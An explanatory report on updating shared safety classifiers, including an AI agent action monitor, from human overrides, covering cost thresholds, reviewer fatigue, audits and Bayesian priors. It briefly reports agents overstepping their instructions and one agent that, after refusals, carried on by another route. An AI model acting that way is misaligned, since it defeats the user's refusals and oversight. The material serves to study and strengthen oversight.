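# Updating safety classifiers from human overrides in shared deployed systems

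## What a shared safety classifier does and why people override it

A safety classifier is a program that estimates how likely a single item is to cause harm. The item might be an email, a social media post, a file or a command that software is about to run. The system around the classifier then lets the item through, stops it or hands it to a person. People often disagree with the outcome, and many systems let them reverse it. For example, a moderator might restore a deleted post, or an employee might send a document that the filter had held back. A reversal is called an override, whether it releases something the classifier blocked or stops something it allowed. Operators want to learn from overrides because they show where the classifier goes wrong on real traffic. But one classifier usually serves many customers, called tenants, and a correction that suits a law firm can be wrong for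 a newsroom.

Email spam filters are an early example. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami et al., 1998) described a filter that estimated the probability that a message was junk, and argued that such a filter should adapt over time and to each user, because hand-written rules needed constant tuning. Gmail later gave its users "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Google (2007) told users not to worry about whether a message was really spam, because anything they hadn't asked for and didn't want was spam to them. Somanchi (2015) explained on Gmail's blog that a click on either button both corrects the user's own mailbox and trains the filters. The same post announced that the filter could now reflect individual preferences, since one person may want a weekly newsletter that another does not.

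### From score to decision

Most classifiers output a score that rises with the estimated risk, often with one score per category of harm. The operator sets thresholds that determine which scores trigger which actions. *Customize Thresholds for Model Classifications*, by the moderation vendor Hive, describes a default in which an image score from 0.7 to 0.9 in certain categories marks the post as needing review, and the customer can route it to a human moderator. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests using a yes-or-no flag for the first decision and the underlying scores for routing and review queues. Scores rank items by risk, but a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of harm. The operator has to check scores against real outcomes before treating them as probabilities.

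Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a classifier screens the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as run commands, edit files and send data. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through a classifier with two stages. The first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons through the same input before giving its output. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and prompts the user.

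A false block is an acceptable item that the classifier stopped, and a missed harm is a harmful item that it allowed. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the benign ones, while the full pipeline blocked only 0.4%. But adding the second stage also increased missed harms. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the share allowed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because it represents only about nine actions, but an increase is expected. A change that allows more acceptable items will usually allow more harmful ones too, unless it brings in new information.

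Sending every action to a person would help only if people had the time and attention to review them all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every agent action as impossible and recommends human decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a small model based on the same idea. It chooses between "execute", "ask" and "refuse", and reserves "ask" for actions that are uncertain or have a high potential impact.

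Reviewers' attention may be the scarcer of the two. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their routine prompts. Only 13.6% of them stopped it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so the gap may well be narrower for engineers guarding their own systems. But reviewers do tire, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with workload. In that model, safety first rises and then falls as the system escalates more cases.

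### What is shared and what is local

Anthropic writes the fixed part of the auto mode classifier's instructions, which covers how to work out what a command actually does and how to tell whether the user authorised it. The fixed instructions and the language model that runs them form the shared model, the part of the system that behaves the same way for every tenant. The instructions also have three slots where customers can specify what to trust, what to block, and which exceptions to make. What a customer writes there belongs to the local layer, which consists of the rules, thresholds or stored cases that apply to one tenant only.

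The list of trusted places matters most. By default the classifier trusts only the working folder and the servers the current project already exchanges code with, so it blocks an upload to the company's own storage until someone adds that storage to the list. Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that the classifier uses this list to decide what "external" means, and that most organisations need to fill in nothing else. Organisations can therefore share a rule against sending secrets outside, even though "outside" begins in a different place for each of them. Some tenants also change the rules. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

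No provider could write all of this down in advance. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) argue in *LiSA* that a guardrail (their word for a classifier or rule set around an AI system) with one definition of harm, fixed before deployment, is too permissive towards new risks and too restrictive towards legitimate work specific to the place where it is used. In their example, colleagues can share information for routine coordination, but sharing may not be fine when the information concerns a client's insurance and nobody has established that the recipient needs it. The two messages could look much alike but differ in who is entitled to the contents, which an outside provider rarely knows. The answer also changes over time. When a firm hires a new auditor, for example, it becomes legitimate to send that auditor the firm's accounts. Kim and colleagues propose a guardrail that adapts after deployment.

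Some disagreement would remain even with perfect local knowledge. Turan had reviewers label 125 agent actions as risky or not. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The set deliberately favoured hard cases, so reviewers would probably agree more on ordinary traffic. Still, when one person overrides the classifier on a hard case, another might well have agreed with the classifier.

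### Who overrides, and what they mean by it

In the simplest override, a reviewer working through a queue of blocked items releases one. Users can also appeal. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets people contest what online platforms do to their posts and accounts. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that people contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal procedures over two years, and that the platforms overturned about 30% of them. These were moderation decisions of every kind, including some made by human moderators, so the figure is weak evidence about classifiers alone.

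An administrator's exception has a wider effect because it also covers future items. Microsoft lets each organisation that uses its email filter keep a list of senders, links and files to allow or block regardless of the filter's verdict. To allow a message that the filter classes as malware or high-confidence phishing, an administrator must first submit the item to Microsoft and confirm that it is clean. By default, allow entries for senders and links expire 45 days after the filter itself begins to rate the item as clean, since the exception is then no longer needed.

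People also report harmful content that moderation missed. An appeals body under the Digital Services Act reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech and overturned 70% of the refusals, according to Courthouse News. Neither that 70% nor the 30% above is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people contest only the decisions they notice and care about (statisticians call this the selective labels problem).

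People override blocks for different reasons. Microsoft sells a tool that stops sensitive documents from leaving a company, and its *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* explains that an employee may respond to a block by overriding it with a business justification or by reporting a false positive. An employee who gives a justification accepts that the file contains what the filter detected but claims a good reason to send it anyway, while one who reports a false positive says the filter misread the file. An operator who logs both as "override" can't tell whether the classifier is misreading files or the policy is too strict.

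### The running example and its cost rule

Suppose a provider screens the actions of AI agents for 200 tenants, and one of its categories is "send a file outside the company". Real systems are strict about this category. In Microsoft's sample policy, an employee can share a document full of personal data with colleagues by giving a justification, but cannot override the block on sharing it externally. Anthropic lists data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination, as something auto mode should never approve. The provider in this example is more flexible and automatically allows an action if it is likely enough to be acceptable.

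How good they must be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let a false block cost 1, roughly the price of some delayed work, and let a missed harm cost 20. Both numbers are assumptions, and only their ratio matters. Let $p$ be the probability that a given action is acceptable. If the system blocks the action, it pays 1 whenever the action was acceptable, so the expected cost is $p$. If the system allows it, it pays 20 whenever the action was harmful, for an expected cost of $20(1-p)$. Allowing is cheaper when

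$$20(1-p) < p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{20}{21} \approx 0.952.$$

The provider should therefore allow an action automatically only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 21. The limit drops to 1 in 101 for a tenant with a leak cost of 100, and rises to 1 in 6 for one that handles little except public brochures and has a leak cost of 5, so the right decision can differ between two tenants with identical evidence.

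Sahami and colleagues applied this rule in the opposite direction. Their filter classed a message as junk only if the probability of junk exceeded 99.9%, because losing a real message is much worse than reading an unwanted one. By the formula above, that threshold implies that a false block is 999 times as bad as a missed piece of junk. They conceded that their method's probabilities were not very accurate, but kept the threshold after looking closely at the values it gave.

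The option of human review does not lower the threshold for automatic release. If a review adds a loss of $c$ and the reviewer is always right, review has a lower expected loss than automatic release whenever $c$ is less than $20(1-p)$. If $c$ is 0.2, automatic release has the lowest expected loss only when $p$ is above 0.99.

Suppose reviewers overturn half of the blocks in this category and are right every time. A tenant who hears that half the blocks are mistakes will probably ask the provider to switch the category off. The table shows the loss from keeping or dropping the block for 1,000 blocked actions, depending on what share of them are acceptable.

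| Acceptable share of blocked actions | Cost of blocking all 1,000 | Cost of allowing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 800 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 900 | 2,000 |
| 20/21 (about 95.2%) | 952 | 952 |
| 98% | 980 | 400 |

At 50%, allowing everything costs twenty times as much as blocking everything. Even a 90% override rate falls short.

A high override rate also doesn't show that the classifier is poor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, so 10,000 actions include 10 harmful ones. At the error rates Anthropic measured for its full pipeline, the classifier blocks about 8 of those 10, along with 0.4% of the 9,990 acceptable actions, which is about 40. A faultless reviewer would overturn 40 of these 48 blocks, or five in six. If a false block counts as 1 and a harmful action as 20, as in the example, the blocks are still worth keeping, because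 the 40 false blocks total 40 and the 8 harms would total 160.

A 50% override rate gives the provider a reason to look for what distinguishes the actions reviewers release from the ones they hold back. If most of the files reviewers release at one tenant are going to its auditor, and most of those they hold back are going to personal email accounts, then "send a file outside the company" is too broad a category for that tenant. Files for the auditor might clear the 0.952 threshold there even though the category as a whole falls far short. The other 199 tenants may have no relationship with that auditor.

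## Turning overrides into labels that can be trusted

To learn from an override, an operator has to turn it into a label, a recorded judgement that the item was acceptable or harmful. The click alone isn't enough to decide which. Suppose an employee at one of the provider's 200 tenants releases a blocked spreadsheet addressed to the firm's auditor. Perhaps the classifier mistook made-up sample data for real client records. It would make the same mistake at any tenant, so the shared model should be corrected. Or perhaps the records are real and this tenant lets its auditor see them. In that case, the classifier identified the records correctly and only the tenant's local layer should change. Or perhaps the employee had a deadline and would have released almost anything, in which case the provider learns nothing about the file.

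Microsoft lets users choose between reporting a false positive and giving a business justification, which separates the first two cases. But it has no option for being in a hurry, and few people would choose that option if it existed.

### Clicks that carry little evidence

Hurried approval is common. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on handling requests, 20.6% said they approve by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not by itself count as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically.

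*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't. The survey doesn't establish why, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

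Anthropic has the most data on this. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts are for routine commands and a careful user would approve nearly all of those too. Users also don't approve everything, and reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. An experiment in which Anthropic planted dangerous commands is better evidence of fatigue. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is rough because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions.

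Some prompts give the reviewer very little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had auto-approved all actions, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code that script contains.

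A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal, because "no" might have applied to one command or to anything that achieved the same end. It can also be unclear how much an approval covers. In most of the missed harms that Anthropic examined, the auto mode classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to more than it covered.

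Even a formal appeal can produce a wrong label. TikTok removed a video in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) reports that automated systems had flagged the video for "violent and criminal behaviour" and that TikTok rejected the charity's appeal. TikTok lifted the penalty on the account after Full Fact completed a quiz about the guidelines, without reassessing the video. It reinstated the video only after the charity published its complaint, and called the removal a moderation error. An operator that collected its training labels after the appeal would have labelled the video a confirmed violation.

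### What to record with each override

An operator can't reconstruct most of this afterwards, so the system has to save it at the moment of the decision.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Score, and the threshold in force | Separates borderline cases from confident errors |
| Version of the model and of the rules | A newer version may no longer make the same mistake |
| Tenant | Similar releases at one tenant suggest a local permission; at many tenants, a misreading |
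| Reviewer's role | An administrator can state the tenant's policy, while an employee waiting to send the file has an interest in the answer |
| Reason for the decision, and how far it extends | Separates a misread file from a permitted one, and one action from a whole approach |
| What the reviewer saw, including whether they saw the score | A reviewer who saw the score may simply have followed it |
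| Time spent, and prompts already answered in the session | Helps to identify hurried or tired decisions |
| How the case reached the reviewer, and with what probability | Lets the operator generalise to cases nobody reviewed |
| Any later reversal | Lets the operator correct the label |

Requiring a reason for an override can discourage reviewers from overriding. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and this group marked fewer figures as wrong. Their accuracy hardly changed, because they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. If a reviewer has to write a justification to release a file but can uphold the block with one click, the operator should expect fewer releases. Asking for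 a short reason for either decision would remove that imbalance. Management can also discourage overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a principle of human oversight that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where the organisation measures throughput.

The score matters because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammogram cases, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers,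 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

But people don't always follow the machine. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers who decide which calls to investigate at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 and marked the highest-risk cases as mandatory, which meant that a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They noticed underestimates too. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

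These workers could still consult the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, although they analysed past decisions and couldn't test this. Even at the hotline, workers left most of the mistaken marks in place. "Mistaken" here means compared with the score the tool should have displayed, which is itself only an estimate of risk. A sceptic might not expect the same results from a reviewer who sees a filename, a score and two buttons, and the hotline result gives no reason to disagree.

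Reviewers can also err by trusting the machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. So an operator can't assume that a visible score always pushes reviewers towards agreement, but it can measure the effect by recording their judgements before and after they see the score. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure of automation bias that uses these two judgements to count how often wrong system output overturns a correct first judgement. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that deciding first also reduces over-reliance.

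### Harms that no override of a block reveals

Suppose the provider's file-sending category now handles 10,000 actions in a month, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier blocks 100 actions, 80 of them harmful, so it makes 20 false blocks and misses 20 harmful actions among the 9,900 it allows. If reviewers look only at blocked actions, even perfect reviewers will find all of the false blocks but none of the missed harms. This is an example of the selective labels problem. If each false block adds 1 to the loss and each missed harm adds 20, as assumed earlier, the false blocks add 20 in total and the missed harms add 400. The overrides therefore concern less than 5% of the loss.

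User reports fill part of the gap, but their number depends on how easy they are to file. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) describes Meta's binding commitment to put its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, where users previously needed 11 to 20. Reports may well rise as a result even if the amount of illegal content stays the same.

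The operator can instead audit allowed actions by having people review a sample of them. A random 1% audit would cover 99 actions and find 0.2 harms on average, and about four in five such audits would find none. Reviewing more of the actions with high scores finds more harm for the same effort. Suppose 400 of the allowed actions scored just below the blocking threshold and contain 16 of the missed harms, while the other 9,500 scored low and contain 4. Auditing 20% of the first group and 0.2% of the second also takes 99 reviews but finds 3.2 harms on average.

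The operator can't simply scale up that result, because the audit over-represents risky actions. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. If action $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of entering the audit and the auditor finds it harmful, it counts as $1/\pi_i$ harms:

$$\hat{H} = \sum_{\substack{i\ \text{audited and}\\ \text{harmful}}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

A harmful action found near the threshold counts as 5, since it stands for itself and four similar ones that the audit skipped. One found among the low scores counts as 500. Each harmful action enters the audit with probability $\pi_i$ and then counts as $1/\pi_i$, so it contributes exactly 1 on average, and the estimate averages 20, the true number of harmful actions.

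The estimated number of missed harms can still be far off in any one month. The table compares three ways to allocate about 99 reviews, assuming the system selects each action independently. The typical error is the standard deviation of that estimate.

| Audited near threshold | Audited at low scores | Harms found on average | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.2 | 44 |
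| 20% | 0.2% | 3.2 | 45 |
| 7% | 0.75% | 1.15 | 27 |

The steep plan in the middle row finds sixteen times as many harms as the random audit but estimates the total no better, because the estimate jumps by 500 whenever a low-scoring harm turns up. It suits an operator who wants examples to learn from. One who wants to know how much harm gets through should choose the gentler weighting in the last row and combine many audits. Over 25 batches of this size, or about 2,500 reviews, the typical error of the average falls to about 5. (Bandit methods, which a later section covers, adjust such choices as results come in.)

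Weighting works only if every allowed action had some chance of being selected for audit and the system recorded that chance. In Claude Code, actions that skip the classifier have no score from it, so an audit that selects actions by score would miss them unless the operator sampled them separately.

Test sets can have the same gap. Anthropic collected the 52 real cases behind its 17% miss rate from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed couldn't enter the set. Even for overreach that people do notice, about nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The company also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside, of which the full pipeline missed 5.7%. The larger sample makes that figure more precise, and the attempts are closer to the file-sending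 category, but they may differ from real ones.

### What appeal rates can and cannot measure

People who appeal are also a self-selected group, which is why appeal figures for the same platforms can look contradictory. Pingen reported that platforms in the European Union overturned about 30% of the decisions that users contested internally. For disputes taken to outside bodies, EFE's *Ley de UE permitió que se revocasen 50 millones de bloqueos* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025. Yet according to the trade site Global Dating Insights, TikTok claimed in its own report that later checks had confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions.

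An accuracy near 98% and a reversal rate of 30% could both be true. If 976 of 1,000 automated removals are right, 24 are wrong. If people then appeal 10 of the wrong removals and 23 of the right ones, 10 of the 33 appeals should succeed, or 30%. The reversal rate would rise if people appealed more of the wrong removals, even with no change in the classifier's decisions. The 97.6% accuracy figure also has a weakness, because its meaning depends on how TikTok chose the decisions it checked.

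Some reversals also involve no finding of error. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned the platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions in its first reporting period. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that some of these rulings went to the user by default because the platform hadn't sent the content. An operator should not train a classifier on these default rulings.

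Some appeals reveal missed harms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) states that the body also accepts disputes about potentially violating content that a platform has left up. According to Courthouse News, the body overturned 83% of TikTok's refusals to remove reported hate speech and 58% of YouTube's. Those cases are useful examples for review, but the overturn rates can't be used to rank the two platforms' classifiers, because different people may have complained about different kinds of post.

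### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

So far we have assumed that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they release 90% of the acceptable actions in the queue and 10% of the harmful ones. Of the 100 blocked actions, they release 18 of the 20 acceptable ones and 8 of the 80 harmful ones. The operator sees a release rate of 26%, although only 20% of the blocks were false, and 8 of the 26 overrides released harmful actions.

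If the operator knows the reviewers' error rates, it can recover the true share. Let $\theta$ be the share of blocked actions that are acceptable, $a$ the probability that a reviewer releases a harmful action, and $b$ the probability that a reviewer upholds the block on an acceptable one. The release rate $r$ combines correct and mistaken releases:

$$r = \theta(1-b) + (1-\theta)a$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

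$$\theta = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b} = \frac{0.26-0.10}{1-0.10-0.10} = 0.20.$$

With only 100 blocks, sampling error alone gives that estimate a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 31%. The correction fixes only the rate, so the operator still doesn't know which 8 of the 26 releases were mistakes. Any single release has an 18 in 26 chance (69%) of being right, well below the 95.2% that automatic release requires in the running example.

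The formula is no help if $a$ and $b$ are unknown, because a release rate of 26% also fits perfect reviewers and 26% false blocks, or reviewers who release 20% of harmful actions and only about 9% false blocks. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about a person who chooses repeatedly among options and misperceives successes and failures at fixed rates. That person's choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose options succeed at the distorted rates, so watching for longer doesn't help distinguish the two. The model concerns learning from rewards, but its distorted success rate has the same algebraic form as the release rate above.

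The operator therefore needs to mix cases with known answers into the ordinary queue. Measuring a 10% release rate to within three percentage points takes about 400 harmful test cases. Reviewers' clicks may also turn out to be barely usable. If tired reviewers release 97% of acceptable actions and 86% of harmful ones, the denominator, which is the difference between those rates, is only 0.11. Dividing by it multiplies any sampling error in the release rate by about nine.

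Test cases have to resemble the real queue, because reviewers catch some kinds of mistakes more often than others. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules. An operator that tested reviewers only on obvious leaks would underestimate how often they release a file that breaks a subtle policy.

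A second reviewer helps a lot if the two reviewers make mistakes independently. At the error rates above, an action that both release has a 95.3% chance of being acceptable, just enough for automatic release. If the second reviewer can see the first one's decision and copies it half the time, that chance drops to about 80%, even though the two agree more often.

People can also make the same mistakes as the classifier. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). The testers had not seen the classifier's decision, so perhaps the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognize as dangerous. If this pattern holds more widely, auditors will do worst on the harms that the classifier misses, which are the ones they are there to find.

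Auditors' false alarms cause a different problem, because harm is rare among allowed actions. If auditors call 10% of acceptable actions harmful, the weighted estimate for the 9,900 allowed actions will average about 1,000 missed harms when there are only 20. The correction formula brings this back to 20 in theory, but if it assumes a 10% false-alarm rate and the true rate is 11%, the corrected estimate will be about 140. A second auditor with the same error rate would still leave about 99 false alarms across the full traffic. But an audit of 99 actions produces only ten or so alarms, so the operator can investigate each one properly, for example by asking the tenant who the recipient was and what they were entitled to see.

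## Combining the model's belief with local evidence

One of the provider's 200 tenants reviews 12 blocked file transfers and releases 9 of them. On that record alone, 75% of its blocks are false. Across all tenants, 20% of blocks in this category were false, but with only 12 cases, chance could explain part of the gap. Bayesian updating is a rule for combining the two figures. It starts with a prior, the belief about an unknown rate before counting the new cases, and ends with a posterior, the belief afterwards. For now, we again assume that reviewers are always right and that the 12 cases are typical of the tenant's blocks.

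### The update step by step

Let $\theta$ be the share of this tenant's blocked actions that are acceptable. The provider doesn't know $\theta$, so it spreads its belief over all values between 0 and 1. The usual choice for a share is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$:

$$p(\theta) \propto \theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}, \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

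If the shared model's belief is Beta(2, 8), its mean is 20% and 95% of its probability lies between 3% and 48%, so it allows for tenants that differ a good deal from the average.

If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing 9 releases and 3 upheld blocks in a particular order is $\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this probability:

$$\theta^{1}(1-\theta)^{7} \times \theta^{9}(1-\theta)^{3} = \theta^{10}(1-\theta)^{10}.$$

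The result has the shape of a Beta(11, 11) distribution, with a mean of 0.50 and a 95% range from 30% to 70%. In general, $s$ releases and $f$ upheld blocks turn Beta($a$, $b$) into Beta($a+s$, $b+f$). The provider therefore needs to store only two numbers per tenant and add 1 to one of them after each review.

Medical statisticians use the same update for the share of patients who respond to a drug. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that the prior's parameters act as pseudo-counts. Beta(2, 8) carries as much weight as 10 real cases, of which 2 were acceptable and 8 harmful. The total, $a+b$, is the prior strength (Ji calls it the prior effective sample size). The posterior mean is then an average of the two starting figures, weighted by the number of cases behind each:

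$$\frac{10}{22}\times 0.20 + \frac{12}{22}\times 0.75 = 0.50.$$

### Choosing the prior strength

The provider could have kept the prior mean of 0.20 and chosen a different strength. The table shows how much the strength affects the result with the same 9 releases out of 12.

| Prior strength | Prior | Typical gap between a tenant and the average | Weight on the prior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
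| 2 | Beta(0.4, 1.6) | 23 points | 14% | 0.67 |
| 10 | Beta(2, 8) | 12 points | 45% | 0.50 |
| 100 | Beta(20, 80) | 4 points | 89% | 0.26 |

Choosing the strength is the main decision in the calculation. It is easiest to judge from the third column, which gives the prior's standard deviation. Choosing a strength of 100 means assuming that tenants' false-block shares mostly lie within a few points of 20%. A provider with records from many tenants can check that assumption and estimate the strength from those records, as a later section explains.

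All three estimates are well below the 0.952 required for automatic release, so this tenant's block stays on whichever strength is chosen. The choice matters less as cases accumulate. If the tenant had released 900 of 1,200 blocks, the posterior means would be 0.75, 0.75 and 0.71. Strength matters most in the first few dozen cases, which a small tenant may take months to accumulate.

A prior can also make an estimate worse. *Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running estimate of how often an AI agent succeeds with each of its reusable sets of instructions, and works out when a posterior mean is more accurate than the raw success rate. The prior makes the estimate steadier but pulls it towards the prior mean, so it helps only if the true rate is close enough to that mean. In the running example, the paper's formula for squared error implies that, after 12 cases, the posterior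 mean from a Beta(2, 8) prior is more accurate on average than the raw rate if the tenant's true share is between about 7% and 47%. For a tenant whose true share is 75%, the raw rate is more accurate on average.

Their experiment also had mixed results. On 40 financial tasks, an agent that chose its instructions using posteriors solved 28 with each of two language models, while one that used raw rates solved 15 and 18. In a different agent framework, the agent using posteriors scored 21 and 26, and the one using raw rates scored 21 and 23.

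An operator with no records could ask a language model for a prior. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) used probabilities from GPT-4o as pseudo-counts and found they beat a uniform prior, most clearly with 3 to 30 samples. The benefit may disappear quickly as data accumulates. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), a prior from Claude Opus 4.7 reduced prediction error by 3.2% on a partly synthetic benchmark with 20 data points, but with 35 or more, no language model's prior beat a weak conventional one.

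Language models seem least reliable at judging how strong a prior should be. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) reports that the models were generally overconfident when they proposed moderately informative priors. None of this work concerned safety classifiers, but an operator who takes the prior's mean from a language model should probably set its strength independently.

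### Turning a classifier's score into a prior

The prior can also come from the classifier's own scores. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) groups predictions by score and gives each group a weak prior whose mean is the group's average score. For blocked actions with an average risk score of $s$, this gives the acceptable share a prior of Beta($2(1-s)$, $2s$). At $s = 0.8$ this is Beta(0.4, 1.6), the weakest prior in the table above. Replacing the 2 with 10 gives Beta(2, 8). A classifier that outputs only yes or no, like the first stage of Claude Code's auto mode, has no score to convert, so its operator has to use past results.

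The conversion works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning its scores match observed frequencies. If blocked actions score 0.95 on average but only 80% are harmful, the prior of strength 10 becomes Beta(0.5, 9.5). After 9 releases out of 12, the posterior mean is then 0.43, compared with 0.50 for a calibrated score. At strength 100, the posterior mean is 0.13 instead of 0.26.

Researchers usually measure this mismatch as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

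$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $m$.

Guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe, tend to be poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. The models were usually overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on users' messages (WildGuard) and 11.4% on AI responses (MD-Judge). Calibration was worse on messages designed to evade safety rules. WildGuard still classified these messages well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

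More recently, Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four guard models with six general-purpose language models on the same items.

| Model | Acceptable items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |

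Aegis and WildGuard each trained on data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks. Without those results, the guards' average error is 0.13, so they are still better calibrated than the general-purpose models. All four guards date from 2024, and newer classifiers may do better.

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's log-odds by a constant $T$ that the operator fits to labelled cases. With $T = 5$, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.80. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of items, so the operator can adjust its thresholds to keep every decision the same.

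How well this works depends on where the labelled cases come from. Hu fitted $T$ on half of the test items, and the general-purpose models' error on the other half fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. When Liu and colleagues fitted $T$ on one dataset and applied it to the others, WildGuard's average error on users' messages fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's average error on AI responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A provider therefore needs labelled cases from its own traffic, which the audits described in the previous section can supply.

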